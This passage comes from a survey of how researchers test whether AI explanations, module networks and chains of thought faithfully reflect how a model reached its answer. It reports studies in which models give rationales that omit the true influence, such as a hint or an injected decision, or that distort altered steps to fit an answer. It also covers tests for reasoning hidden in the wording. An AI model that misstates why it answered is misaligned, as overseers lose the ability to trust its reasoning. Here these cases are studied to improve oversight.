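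The main objection to rationales is that a persuasive one removes the reason to look further. A developer who reads the museum system's true sentence about the bus has no reason to suspect that the "no" came from the wording of the question. In experiments that add a hint to the question, models often give the answer the hint suggests, with a rationale that cites other reasons. When the flight lands an hour earlier, the system will still answer "no", and its rationale must then contain a mistake, which a traveller can find by doing the arithmetic. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together usually can't check the rationale this way. Van Dort and Heuss cite research in which even misleading explanations increased people's trust in the answer.

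## Checking each step against human annotations

Each step in a decision sequence has a stated task, so a person can do the same task and compare the results. If a module network runs `find[dogs]` on a picture, someone can draw a box around every dog and check whether the module picked out the same ones. Earlier researchers mostly did this informally, on a few examples. Subramanian and colleagues made it a systematic test of what they call module-wise faithfulness, meaning that each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name.

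### How the scoring works

For the picture version, experts annotated 536 examples from NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs. They drew the boxes that each module should return, including modules that look for related objects or for parts, such as a dog's tongue. The researchers gave the networks correct programs to run, so a badly chosen program could not affect the score.

A module selects a box when it gives the box a probability above 0.5. The selection is correct if the box matches an annotated one closely enough that the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Precision, $P$, is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of annotated boxes that the module found. The step score combines them:

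$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the faulty run described earlier, `find[dogs]` gave the black dog a probability of 0.97 and the brown dog 0.35, so it selected the black dog's box and missed the brown dog. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its score is 0.67, even though the system gave the right answer.

| Network | Answer accuracy | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter that sees the image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
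| Counter that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counter without image features | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counter, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small counter, supervised `find` and `filter` | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small counter with both repairs | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The object detector sometimes proposes no suitable box, so even perfect modules would score only 0.89. The network with the flexible counter scored 0.11, although it was almost as accurate as the pretrained model it was built on, which had an accuracy of 71.7% without any modules. In one example, its `find` module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counter still returned the correct number, three.

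The size of the gap depends on the scoring method. The table shows averages over examples. Averaged over individual module calls instead, the flexible counter's network scores 0.39 and the fully repaired one 0.55. If the scoring ignores boxes that narrowly miss an annotated object, the figures are 0.25 and 0.62. The flexible counter's network scores lowest and the fully repaired one highest under every method Subramanian and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the figure of 0.11.

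### Modules that do their neighbours' work

The low scores are consistent with the cause already described. A module that receives too much information, such as the flexible counter, can perform the tasks meant for neighbouring modules, so training gives those modules little pressure to learn them. Too much context can also make a module fail. For a sentence about eating llamas, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because its representation of "llamas" also carried information about "eating" and none of the llamas was eating.

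Subramanian and colleagues tried three fixes, the first of which was a weaker counter. They tested two designs, simple addition and a small learned counter. Both raised the step score to 0.28, but the learned counter reduced accuracy less.

They also blanked out every word except those assigned to the module before encoding the sentence, so that `find[llamas]` received a representation of "llamas" without context from the other words. This made the steps more accurate but the answers less accurate.

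For the last fix, the researchers supervised the steps directly. They first trained `find` and `filter` on a different dataset, which had questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and annotated boxes for the objects. Training penalized the modules for giving a low probability to a box that closely matched an annotated object, or a high probability to one that did not. This raised the step score without reducing accuracy, and combining it with the context-free words gave the best step score, 0.47.

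The improvement was uneven. The score for `find` rose from 0.12 to 0.52, but the score for `relocate`, which moves from an object to one of its parts, fell from 0.27 to 0.21. In the best network, `find` averaged 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, which are rare in the dataset. Some of the remaining errors may come from the annotations. Grass and water are hard to draw a box around, and the objects that `relocate` has to find are often very small.

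### Results on text

The text version answers questions about passages from DROP, a dataset about football games and history. Here each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. Annotators marked the phrases that each module should pick out for 215 questions, and the measure of error is

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the marked phrases and $p_j$ is the module's probability for word $j$. Lower is better. Suppose a passage mentions three touchdowns. A module that divides its probability equally between them has an error of $3 \ln 3$, or about 3.3, which is the lowest possible in this case. A module that gives 0.98 to the longest touchdown and 0.01 to each of the others has an error of about 9.2. Because the minimum depends on the number of phrases, the measure is useful for comparing networks but doesn't say how close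 any of them is to perfect.

A network trained on final answers and 4,000 example programs had an average error of 11.2. *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (2019) had already explained why such training goes wrong. If the question asks for the length of the shortest goal, a module that is supposed to return every goal can return only the shortest one and still lead to the right answer. The paper also proposed generating approximate labels by rule as a remedy. For a question about the longest touchdown, the rule finds every "touchdown" in the passage and labels the nearest number as its length.

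When Subramanian and colleagues added labels of this kind, the error fell from 11.2 to 6.5. The labels covered only the modules that find numbers and dates, but the error for the general `find` module also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6. Answer quality, which DROP measures from 0 to 100, went from 65.3 to 65.7, so the better steps did not make the answers worse here.

The error also depended on which modules the network had. Without the modules that sort and compare numbers, the error was 8.4. The paper calls this a deterioration, which makes sense only relative to the labelled version's 6.5. In networks trained without example programs, removing `extract-answer`, the module that takes an answer straight from the passage, reduced the error from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer quality from 63.5 to 60.8.

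Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, found a way to improve the steps without labelling them. "How many field goals were scored?" and "What was the shortest field goal?" both require `find[field goal]`, and the result should be the same for both. But the module reads "field goal" in the context of each question, so it can return every field goal for one and only the shortest for the other. Their training method adds a penalty for the difference between the two outputs, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

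$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1)$$

KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Two modules could agree on the same wrong output. But an output containing only the shortest field goal would give the wrong count, so a shortcut is less likely to work for both questions. Gupta and colleagues report more accurate steps and better performance on unfamiliar combinations of steps.

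### Performance on new kinds of question

If a network has learned the separate steps, it should be able to combine them in new ways. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on text by training a network on questions that ask for the largest number or a greater-than comparison, then testing it on questions that ask for the smallest number or a less-than comparison. Labels for the intermediate outputs raised answer quality from 32.3 to 78.3. This large gain makes sense because a `find` module that returns only the longest touchdown is useless when the question asks for the shortest. But the labels also gave the network extra information about the passages, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from correct steps.

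They found no such benefit for pictures. They tested the networks on new kinds of question: ones that needed longer programs than those in training, more uses of `filter`, or a combination of modules that never occurred in training. The networks with more accurate steps did not answer these questions any better, and the one with the flexible counter, which had the least accurate steps, tended to do best.

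### Checking proofs with a theorem prover

In formal logic, a program can replace the human annotators. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on artificial puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts and rules in invented words, such as "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef", and asks which of four statements follows. The model wrote out its reasoning, but the training rewarded only a correct final answer in the required format.

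The researchers then gave the model 500 new puzzles, four times each, and audited the runs that ended in a correct answer. A parser extracted every assertion that someone has or lacks a property, leaving out hypothetical ones. A theorem prover, which mechanically works out what follows from a set of statements, checked each assertion. For comparison, the researchers audited a second copy of Qwen3-4B that they had trained to imitate correct proofs.

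| | Rewarded for final answers | Trained on correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs, out of 2,000 | 1,768 | 1,941 |
| Assertions per run | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Assertions that follow from the puzzle | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Runs that explicitly derive the chosen answer | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Runs in which earlier assertions entail the answer | 89.4% | 97.7% |

So a model can learn to write mostly valid proofs without any reward for the steps. The true share of well-supported answers may be above 89.4%, because the audit could reject valid arguments that use elimination or skip a step. On the other hand, although 94.6% of the model's assertions follow from the puzzle, it writes so many that an average of 2.7 per run don't. The model trained on proofs makes about one such assertion in every eight runs. But training on proofs lowered its average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49.4%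 to 24.1%, while rewarding final answers raised the average to 55.7%.

These puzzles resembled the training puzzles, and Puduppully and colleagues found invalid traces mainly on problems harder than those in training. Steps are also less reliable in more open-ended tasks. In question answering with retrieved documents, *PRO-Step* (2026) reports that 26.8% of its model's correct answers had at least one flawed intermediate step, even though the model's training was designed to improve individual steps.

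### Correct steps and used steps

Trott and colleagues' example of the sleeve counted as a tie shows that a low step score doesn't always mean the record is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to evaluate faithfulness, because the labels reflect what people think the model should do. By that standard, module-wise faithfulness partly measures plausibility.

The objection is weaker when the explanation is the program alone. A reader who sees only `find[dogs]` will assume that the module found the dogs, and if it didn't, the name misdescribes the computation. If the reader also sees the probabilities, and the counter simply adds them up, the record accurately shows a faulty step. The step score is the same whether or not the explanation includes the probabilities.

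A high step score doesn't establish faithfulness either, because the answer may not depend on the correct step. For example, a flexible counting module could produce an answer without using the output of a perfect `find` module. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the earlier assertions were usually sufficient for the answer, but the model had access to the puzzle throughout, so it may not have needed all of them.

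Image-cropping agents, which answer questions about small details by enlarging parts of a picture, can answer correctly without enlarging the relevant part. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether the crops contained the object in the question. Among correct answers, at least one crop contained the object in only 57% of cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. Hou and colleagues then trained their own agent, CodeV, with an additional reward for relevant crops. Its rate was roughly 1.3 to 2 times that of the other agents that regularly used crops.

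CodeV's crops were more relevant, but it often did not use what they showed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced each agent's first crop with one that showed the object or one that didn't, and checked what the agent wrote next. CodeV failed to recognise the object in 87.9% of the crops that showed it, and DeepEyes reported the object in 98.8% of the crops that did not. All three agents cropped images for more than 94% of questions, but cropping raised their accuracy by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered it.

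Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agents could answer many of their training questions from the whole picture, so they had little reason to learn from the crops. The team trained a new agent on questions for which a correct crop improved its answers. This agent correctly reported whether the object was present in 94.5% of the replaced crops, and cropping raised its accuracy on a set of very detailed images from 71.5% to 77.3%.

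### Why free text is different

This test has no direct equivalent for free-text rationales. Each module has a set task before it runs and its output goes to another module, but nobody assigns tasks to the sentences of a rationale. Annotators can still judge whether those sentences are true and support the answer, as Camburu and colleagues did. However, the sentence about the museum bus would pass both checks regardless of how the system arrived at "no".

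Before checking a long chain of thought, researchers have to decide what the steps are. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to divide 1,260 traces into about 248,000 steps and link each one to the earlier steps it builds on. In traces from reasoning models, 79.6% of the incorrect steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer, and the remaining 14.4% led to a wrong one. The number of errors in a trace is therefore a poor guide to whether they affected the answer.

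The links between steps describe the argument in the text, but the model may not have used the text that way. Lee and colleagues compared the links with a measure of how much hiding one step changes the model's predictions for a later one. On competition mathematics problems, this measure predicted the links little better than a rule that connects each step to the ones just before it.

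## Changing the recorded steps

To find out which parts of a chain of thought a model used, researchers change a step and see whether the answer changes too.

Suppose a language model answers the museum question by writing that the bus leaves at 15:00 and arrives at 15:40, after the museum has closed. A researcher changes the departure to 14:30, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. The ride takes 40 minutes, so the passenger would now arrive at 15:10, before the museum closes, and a model that relies on the written departure time should answer "yes". If it still answers "no", it may have ignored the written time. It may also have spotted the error and worked out the time again, because it can still see the question, which puts the departure 50 minutes after a 14:10 landing. Almost every test of this kind leaves both explanations possible.

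### Four early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four tests on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. Many later tests build on these four. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences.

- Early answering: the researchers cut the chain short after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. If the model already gives its final answer at that point, the remaining sentences probably didn't affect it.
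- Adding mistakes: another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model wrote the rest of the chain from there.
- Paraphrasing: a model that hadn't seen the question reworded the beginning of the chain. A fall in accuracy could mean that the exact wording carried information that readers can't see.
- Filler: a string of dots replaced the chain. If dots alone improved accuracy, the model would be using the extra processing time for reasoning that it doesn't write down.

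For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the chain came before the cut or the mistake. Their score is the area between this curve and 100%. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Cutting short | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
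| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the model's answer to more than 60% of the AQuA questions, but to fewer than 10% of the questions in three of the easier sets. On LogiQA, it changed many answers without improving accuracy, so gains in accuracy are a poor substitute for these tests.

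Paraphrasing the steps hardly affected accuracy, and dots didn't improve it. These results are evidence that this model neither hides a code in the wording of its steps nor uses the extra processing time for unwritten reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. They suspect the larger model could often answer confidently without a chain. They don't treat any of the tests as proof of faithfulness, because they had no independent way to observe how the model reasoned.

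### Subquestions answered separately

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses two of these tests to compare ways of reasoning. One question the model had to answer was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. In the method the paper calls factored decomposition, the model first writes subquestions, such as how many members each band had. It then answers these in separate calls that don't include the original question. The model can use the answers to write more subquestions, and a final call gives it the original question with all the subquestions and their answers.

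They compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes the subquestions and answers as one continuous text. All the methods used the same underlying model as Claude 1.3. In the table, higher sensitivity means the intervention affected the final answer more.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity to cutting short | Sensitivity to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
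| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7% | – | – |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7 |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6 |

Answering the subquestions separately made answers nearly twice as sensitive to cutting the recorded steps short and more than three times as sensitive to mistakes in them. It also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, two thirds of what chain of thought had gained over answering without reasoning.

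The intermediate method was almost as accurate as chain of thought. It was much more sensitive to mistakes in the recorded steps, but hardly more sensitive to having those steps cut short. The model may be able to fill in a missing subanswer but tend to use a wrong one if it is in the text. The two tests can therefore give different impressions of the same method.

In factored decomposition, the final call includes the original question, so the model could answer from the question alone. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that it could ignore subanswers that conflict with the answer it would otherwise give. The design doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the steps, so their scores measure only how much it tends to do so.

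### Replacing the steps with random ones

Fu and colleagues measured the effect of the whole chain by replacing parts of it with random content. The resulting change in average accuracy, their average treatment effect, is hard to compare between models. If random steps reduce one model's accuracy from 0.9 to 0 and another's from 0.7 to 0, both models have lost everything, but the first has the larger effect. The relative average treatment effect corrects for this:

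$$\text{R-ATE} = \frac{\text{ATE}}{\text{largest possible ATE}}$$

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes a long exploratory text called its thinking, and then a shorter series of steps that leads to the answer. On additions of nine-digit numbers, its accuracy was normally 0.996. With random steps it fell to 0.278, so the relative size of the effect is

$$\frac{0.996 - 0.278}{0.996} \approx 72.1\%$$

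Randomising the thinking instead left accuracy at 0.994, a relative effect of only 0.2%. Fu and colleagues kept the later steps unchanged while they randomised the thinking, so any influence it had already had on those steps would remain. The result therefore doesn't show that the thinking was useless. In the museum table, scrambling the departure while leaving the arrival at 15:40 wouldn't change the answer either.

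On the same additions, random steps reduced GPT-4's accuracy only from 0.998 to 0.994. On multiplications of three-digit numbers, they reduced it from 0.816 to 0.040, a relative drop of about 95%. GPT-4 could apparently do the additions without its steps but not the multiplications, so a model's reliance on its steps can depend on the task.

Random steps reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on multiplication from 0.990 to 0.652, a smaller drop than on addition. Ability alone doesn't explain these results. A model may follow written steps even when it could solve the problem without them.

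Across all the tasks, 30% of the results for chat models and 63% of those for reasoning models fitted a causal chain, in which the reasoning affects the answer but a biased instruction does not. Among the reasoning models, the figure was 83% for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with rewards for correct answers, and 50% for three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also reached 50%, so imitation doesn't seem to have made the answers depend more on the reasoning.

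### Removing one sentence at a time

Random steps can show that a chain matters, but not which parts of it do. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. They call the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer "necessity", and the share that lead to the original answer when presented alone "sufficiency". Their overall score is

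$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

The score is high when most sentences matter and few are enough by themselves. In the paper's medical example, Claude Opus 4.6-R lists the findings that point to a diagnosis. Across 486 medical questions, removing a single sentence changed this model's answer less than 2% of the time. Other models gave very different results.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | School maths: necessity | School maths: sufficiency |
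|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes individual steps matter, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' results. But their argument is partly circular, because they classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training based on how it behaved in their tests. Grok-4's developer hasn't said whether it trained the mode this way.

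The figures for o4-mini on sentiment also look odd. The task is to label a film review as positive or negative, so random guessing would match the original answer about half the time. A sufficiency of 1.6% suggests that the model often failed to return a usable label when it received only one sentence of reasoning. This failure may also explain some of its high necessity.

Kimi-K2.5 is the most puzzling case. Its accuracy on school maths rose from 2% without a chain of thought to 96% with one, yet removing a sentence from the chain changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding", meaning that the reasoning helps but the particular steps are interchangeable. Another explanation might be that the chain repeats information.

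### Measuring confidence

A step can also make a model more or less sure without changing its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this with logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let $m$ be the margin between the logit of the correct answer and that of its strongest rival. Ye and colleagues put an error into one step, cut off everything after it, and calculate

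$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

NLDD stands for normalised logit difference decay. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score near 0 means that the error made little difference, and a negative score means that it made the model more confident in the correct answer. (The paper also divides both margins by a constant for each model, but this cancels out.)

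They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On school maths, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder both scored above 96. On logic puzzles, Llama scored 84.3, DeepSeek-Coder scored 20.6, and Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 even though 99.0% of its answers were correct.

Ye and colleagues describe Gemma's reasoning on the puzzles as a rationalisation that the answer doesn't depend on. A score near 0 would support that description better than −52.5 does, because Gemma's confidence did change, though not in the expected direction. The intervention also shortens the chain, so the missing text may have affected Gemma as much as the error did.

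Errors had the greatest effect about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. Ye and colleagues call this point the "reasoning horizon" and suggest that steps after it contribute little. That would make sense if the earlier steps already contained nearly everything the model needed to finish.

### Putting a decision into the reasoning

The interventions described so far damage a chain of reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, instead add a decision to it, a method they call Thought Injection. One of their 50 requests is for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and without an injection the models nearly always include Einstein. They start the model's reasoning with a decision to leave him out, worded as the model's own thought. The reason given is either extreme (he is human and the model hates humans) or more plausible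 (propagandists have misused his name). The model then continues the reasoning and writes its list.

The researchers then ask the model why the list doesn't mention Einstein. They count its answer as an admission if it gives the injected reason as the model's own.

| Model | Item listed, no injection | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Admits extreme reason | Admits plausible reason |
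|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The injected sentence clearly affected the lists. But the result is weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning, because the sentence is a direct instruction about what to leave out. The requests also have no single correct answer, so the model can't check the sentence against a calculation.

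The reasoning contained the true cause of the omission, but when asked the follow-up question, the model usually gave a different reason, for instance that it had preferred scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century. That reason is a post-hoc rationale for an answer whose trace was causally faithful. The rates of admission may be somewhat too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question even when the list still included the item and there was no omission to explain.

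### Unused, redundant or repaired

In many of these experiments, changing a step in the chain does not change the answer. The model may not have used that step, but it may also have corrected the error, or the same information may appear elsewhere in the chain.

A chain can easily contain redundant sentences. Suppose the museum chain contains "The bus arrives at 15:40" and "The passenger will be ten minutes late". Removing either one leaves enough to answer "no", so a test that removes one sentence at a time would find neither necessary, even though removing both might change the answer.

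Basu and Chakraborty recognise this problem but argue that it can't explain their lowest scores. They reason that if a chain contains $k$ independent routes to the answer, removing a sentence can change the answer at most $1/k$ of the time. They infer that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd for judging a film review. The inference is wrong because their inequality sets a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, since removing one sentence can break only one of them. GPT-5.4 may well have ignored its reasoning about film reviews, but the low score doesn't rule out redundancy.

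It is better to look for sets of steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) defines a core subsequence as the shortest set of steps that still leads to the correct answer and from which no step can be dropped. The set must also be "attainable", which roughly means that the model could plausibly have written those steps in response to the question. Without this condition, the sentence "The answer is no" would always qualify. The steps in a core subsequence are enough to reach the answer, but the model may have used others in the original run.

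Reasoning models often repair altered chains. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) changed correct chains from nine open models at five points. They inserted material such as wrong steps, false facts, random characters, Wikipedia paragraphs and the beginnings of unrelated reasoning. The model then continued eight times from each altered chain. In most settings, most of its answers were correct for nearly every problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

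The text after each change shows how this happened. After a false claim about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Expressions of doubt, which normally appeared in about 15% of sentences, became more frequent just after a change. The models also wrote more. An inserted Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 167% in seven of the models and by more than 600% in the other two. The change clearly had an effect in these runs, but a test that records only final answers would not detect it.

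Repair also complicates the paraphrasing test. When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the chain, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other intervention. By Lanham and colleagues' reasoning, this could mean that the wording carried hidden information. But the rewording had removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, usually with much less reasoning. They probably lost accuracy because they checked themselves less. In a separate experiment on logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an early switch to an unrelated topic raised the share of problems the models mostly solved, by 20.5 percentage points.

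Recovery depends mainly on which model continues the chain. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued altered chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model recovered on only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's chains.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (*Schrödinger's CoT*, 2026) looked more closely at what a repair shows. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, 256 additions of three-digit numbers and changed one digit in a written step. For example, where the chain should continue with 511 + 30, they wrote 611 + 30. The model would write 641 next if it used this step and 541 if it ignored the change. On average across the steps, the model gave the result that followed from the change 39.3% of the time.

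After the model finished its reasoning, they read 60 of the results. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In another 13.3%, it gave the right answer without stating that this contradicted its reasoning. In the remaining 10.0%, it added a step that made the error look intentional. For example, one chain started from 252 + 175, continued as "252 + 500 - 325" and reached the correct total of 427.

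The last two patterns look like rationalisation, because the model reached an answer that its written steps didn't support or distorted the steps to fit it. The open corrections are harder to interpret. The model may have redone the sum, or it may already have had the total and detected that the altered step led to a different result.

Kang and colleagues also found signs that changing a step makes a model rely on it less. A language model's attention mechanism controls how much its processing at each position draws on other positions. The researchers recorded attention patterns from unaltered runs and forced the model to use them while it read an altered step. The model then gave the result that followed from the change 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it set its own attention and 14.7% when it used patterns recorded from other altered runs.

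The model therefore seems to detect the inconsistency and rely less on the altered number. If so, the ordinary test underestimates how much the model relies on that step when the chain is unaltered. This is direct evidence against Basu and Chakraborty's necessary assumption that the model treats an altered chain as it would treat its own. But the evidence comes from one model doing simple sums, and the effect was weaker for most of the other steps that Kang and colleagues checked.

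These findings make a changed answer easier to interpret than an unchanged one. If editing the departure time changes the museum answer to "yes", but rewording the same sentence without changing its meaning leaves the answer at "no", the model can use the written time. If the edit has no effect, researchers have to read what the model wrote next and change the time everywhere else it appears before they can conclude that the model did not use the step.

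### What counts as answering without reasoning

A common shortcut is to compare a model's answers with and without a chain of thought. Equally good answers don't show that the chain is unnecessary, because a model told not to reason may do so anyway.

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting a direct answer. For a requested answer, the researchers tell the model to give only the result. For a forced answer, they write the start of the reply and limit the model to 16 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning.

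Models often did not follow the request. On average, 29 open models went past 16 tokens in 43% of their requested answers to school maths problems. Much of the extra text was only restatement, but 63% of these longer answers contained a real reasoning step. Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study, gave long answers to 79% of the competition maths problems even with its reasoning mode switched off.

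With chain of thought, Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 percentage points over its requested answers to these problems and 16.0 points over its forced answers. The model was already reasoning in its requested answers, so the smaller gain understates how much it needs written reasoning.

The choice also affects how models compare. When Ariel and colleagues switched from one kind of direct answer to the other, about one in five pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by gain. Rewording the request swapped 13% of pairs on school maths, compared with 1% for forced answers.

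Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes is fairly safe from this problem because they started the answer for the model and read off the probability of each option. Basu and Chakraborty's results are more vulnerable. They call a chain decorative if single steps don't matter and the chain adds no more than 20 points to the accuracy the model gets when asked to answer without one. If a model reasons in those answers anyway, its chain could be called decorative even though the model needs to reason. The opposite error is also possible. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on sentiment when asked for a one-word answer, far worse than guessing, so many of its replies were probably unusable. Counting these as wrong makes the chain look more valuable than it is.

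Forcing an answer by starting a reply and cutting it short can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to reasoning, and Ariel and colleagues say that neither method isolates the effect of reasoning. Their results also limit Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depend less on their chains. When chain of thought was compared with forced answers, stronger models gained more from it on all three main benchmarks, which included harder problems with free-form answers that even a strong model often can't solve immediately.

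### Tests of systems with a bottleneck

Some designs make the answer depend on the record, so a changed answer is expected. In Faithful CoT, changing the wait in the code from 50 minutes to 20 makes the solver return "true". One run of this test confirms that the software works as described, and repeating it on thousands of questions adds little.

Interventions are more useful for finding leaks. If someone overwrites the arrival in the museum table and the answer stays the same when it should change, the comparison step must be getting information from somewhere else. The same test would expose a flexible counting module that ignores the output of `find[dogs]`. It also suits factored decomposition, because the final call still receives the original question.

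Damaging the chain is less informative after Markovian training, because the model has only the chain to answer from. Paraphrasing is a better test. If a rewording keeps the meaning but changes the answer, the model was probably using something in the chain that a reader would overlook. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, rewording removed expressions of doubt, which is a reason to check what else was lost before concluding that the chain contains a hidden code.

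Changing the steps cannot show why the system wrote them. A program consisting only of a guessed `answer = False` would pass the test, since changing the line to `answer = True` reverses the result.

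## Changing the question or adding a hint

Editing a trace shows whether the answer depends on it. Researchers change the question instead when they want to test whether an explanation mentions what influenced the answer. If adding a few words changes the answer, the explanation should mention those words. This method also works for post-hoc rationales because it doesn't require editing the explanation.

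### Removing highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues introduced two measures for highlights in 2020. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when someone removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the highlighted words remain. With $x$ for the input, $r$ for the highlighted words and $y$ for the model's original answer,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

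Suppose a model answers "no" to the museum question with probability 0.90, and the highlight is "15:30" and "40 minutes". Without those words, the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those words, it is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Redundancy is also a problem here. If the passage gives the closing time twice and the highlight covers one mention, removing that mention may change nothing, even if the model used it. Removing text also leaves gaps that ordinary input doesn't have, which may cause some of the fall in confidence.

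Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compared the words that models highlight to explain their answers with the words that attribution methods highlight. In the current version of the study, four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters classified a text and then picked the words that supported a correct answer. The researchers masked the highlighted words a few at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. On film reviews and on news articles about forced labour, masking the words the models had picked produced the steepest fall. The attribution methods often gave high scores to formatting, such as the special marker at the start of a text, or to publishers' names and dates.

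The comparison, however, favours the models' choices. The researchers masked the models' chosen words in order of measured effect, most damaging first, but masked the attribution methods' words in the order those methods ranked them. When they masked the models' choices in random order, the effect was smaller. The experiment is good evidence that the models' selections contain influential words, but weaker evidence that models choose better highlights than attribution methods do.

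### Inserting a word

A free-text explanation may use none of the input's words, so there may be nothing to delete. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead add a word to the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the new explanation mentions it. In an example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", it answered "contradiction" and explained that "A man is not a tall person." The explanation doesn't mention the colour, so the researchers count it as unfaithful.

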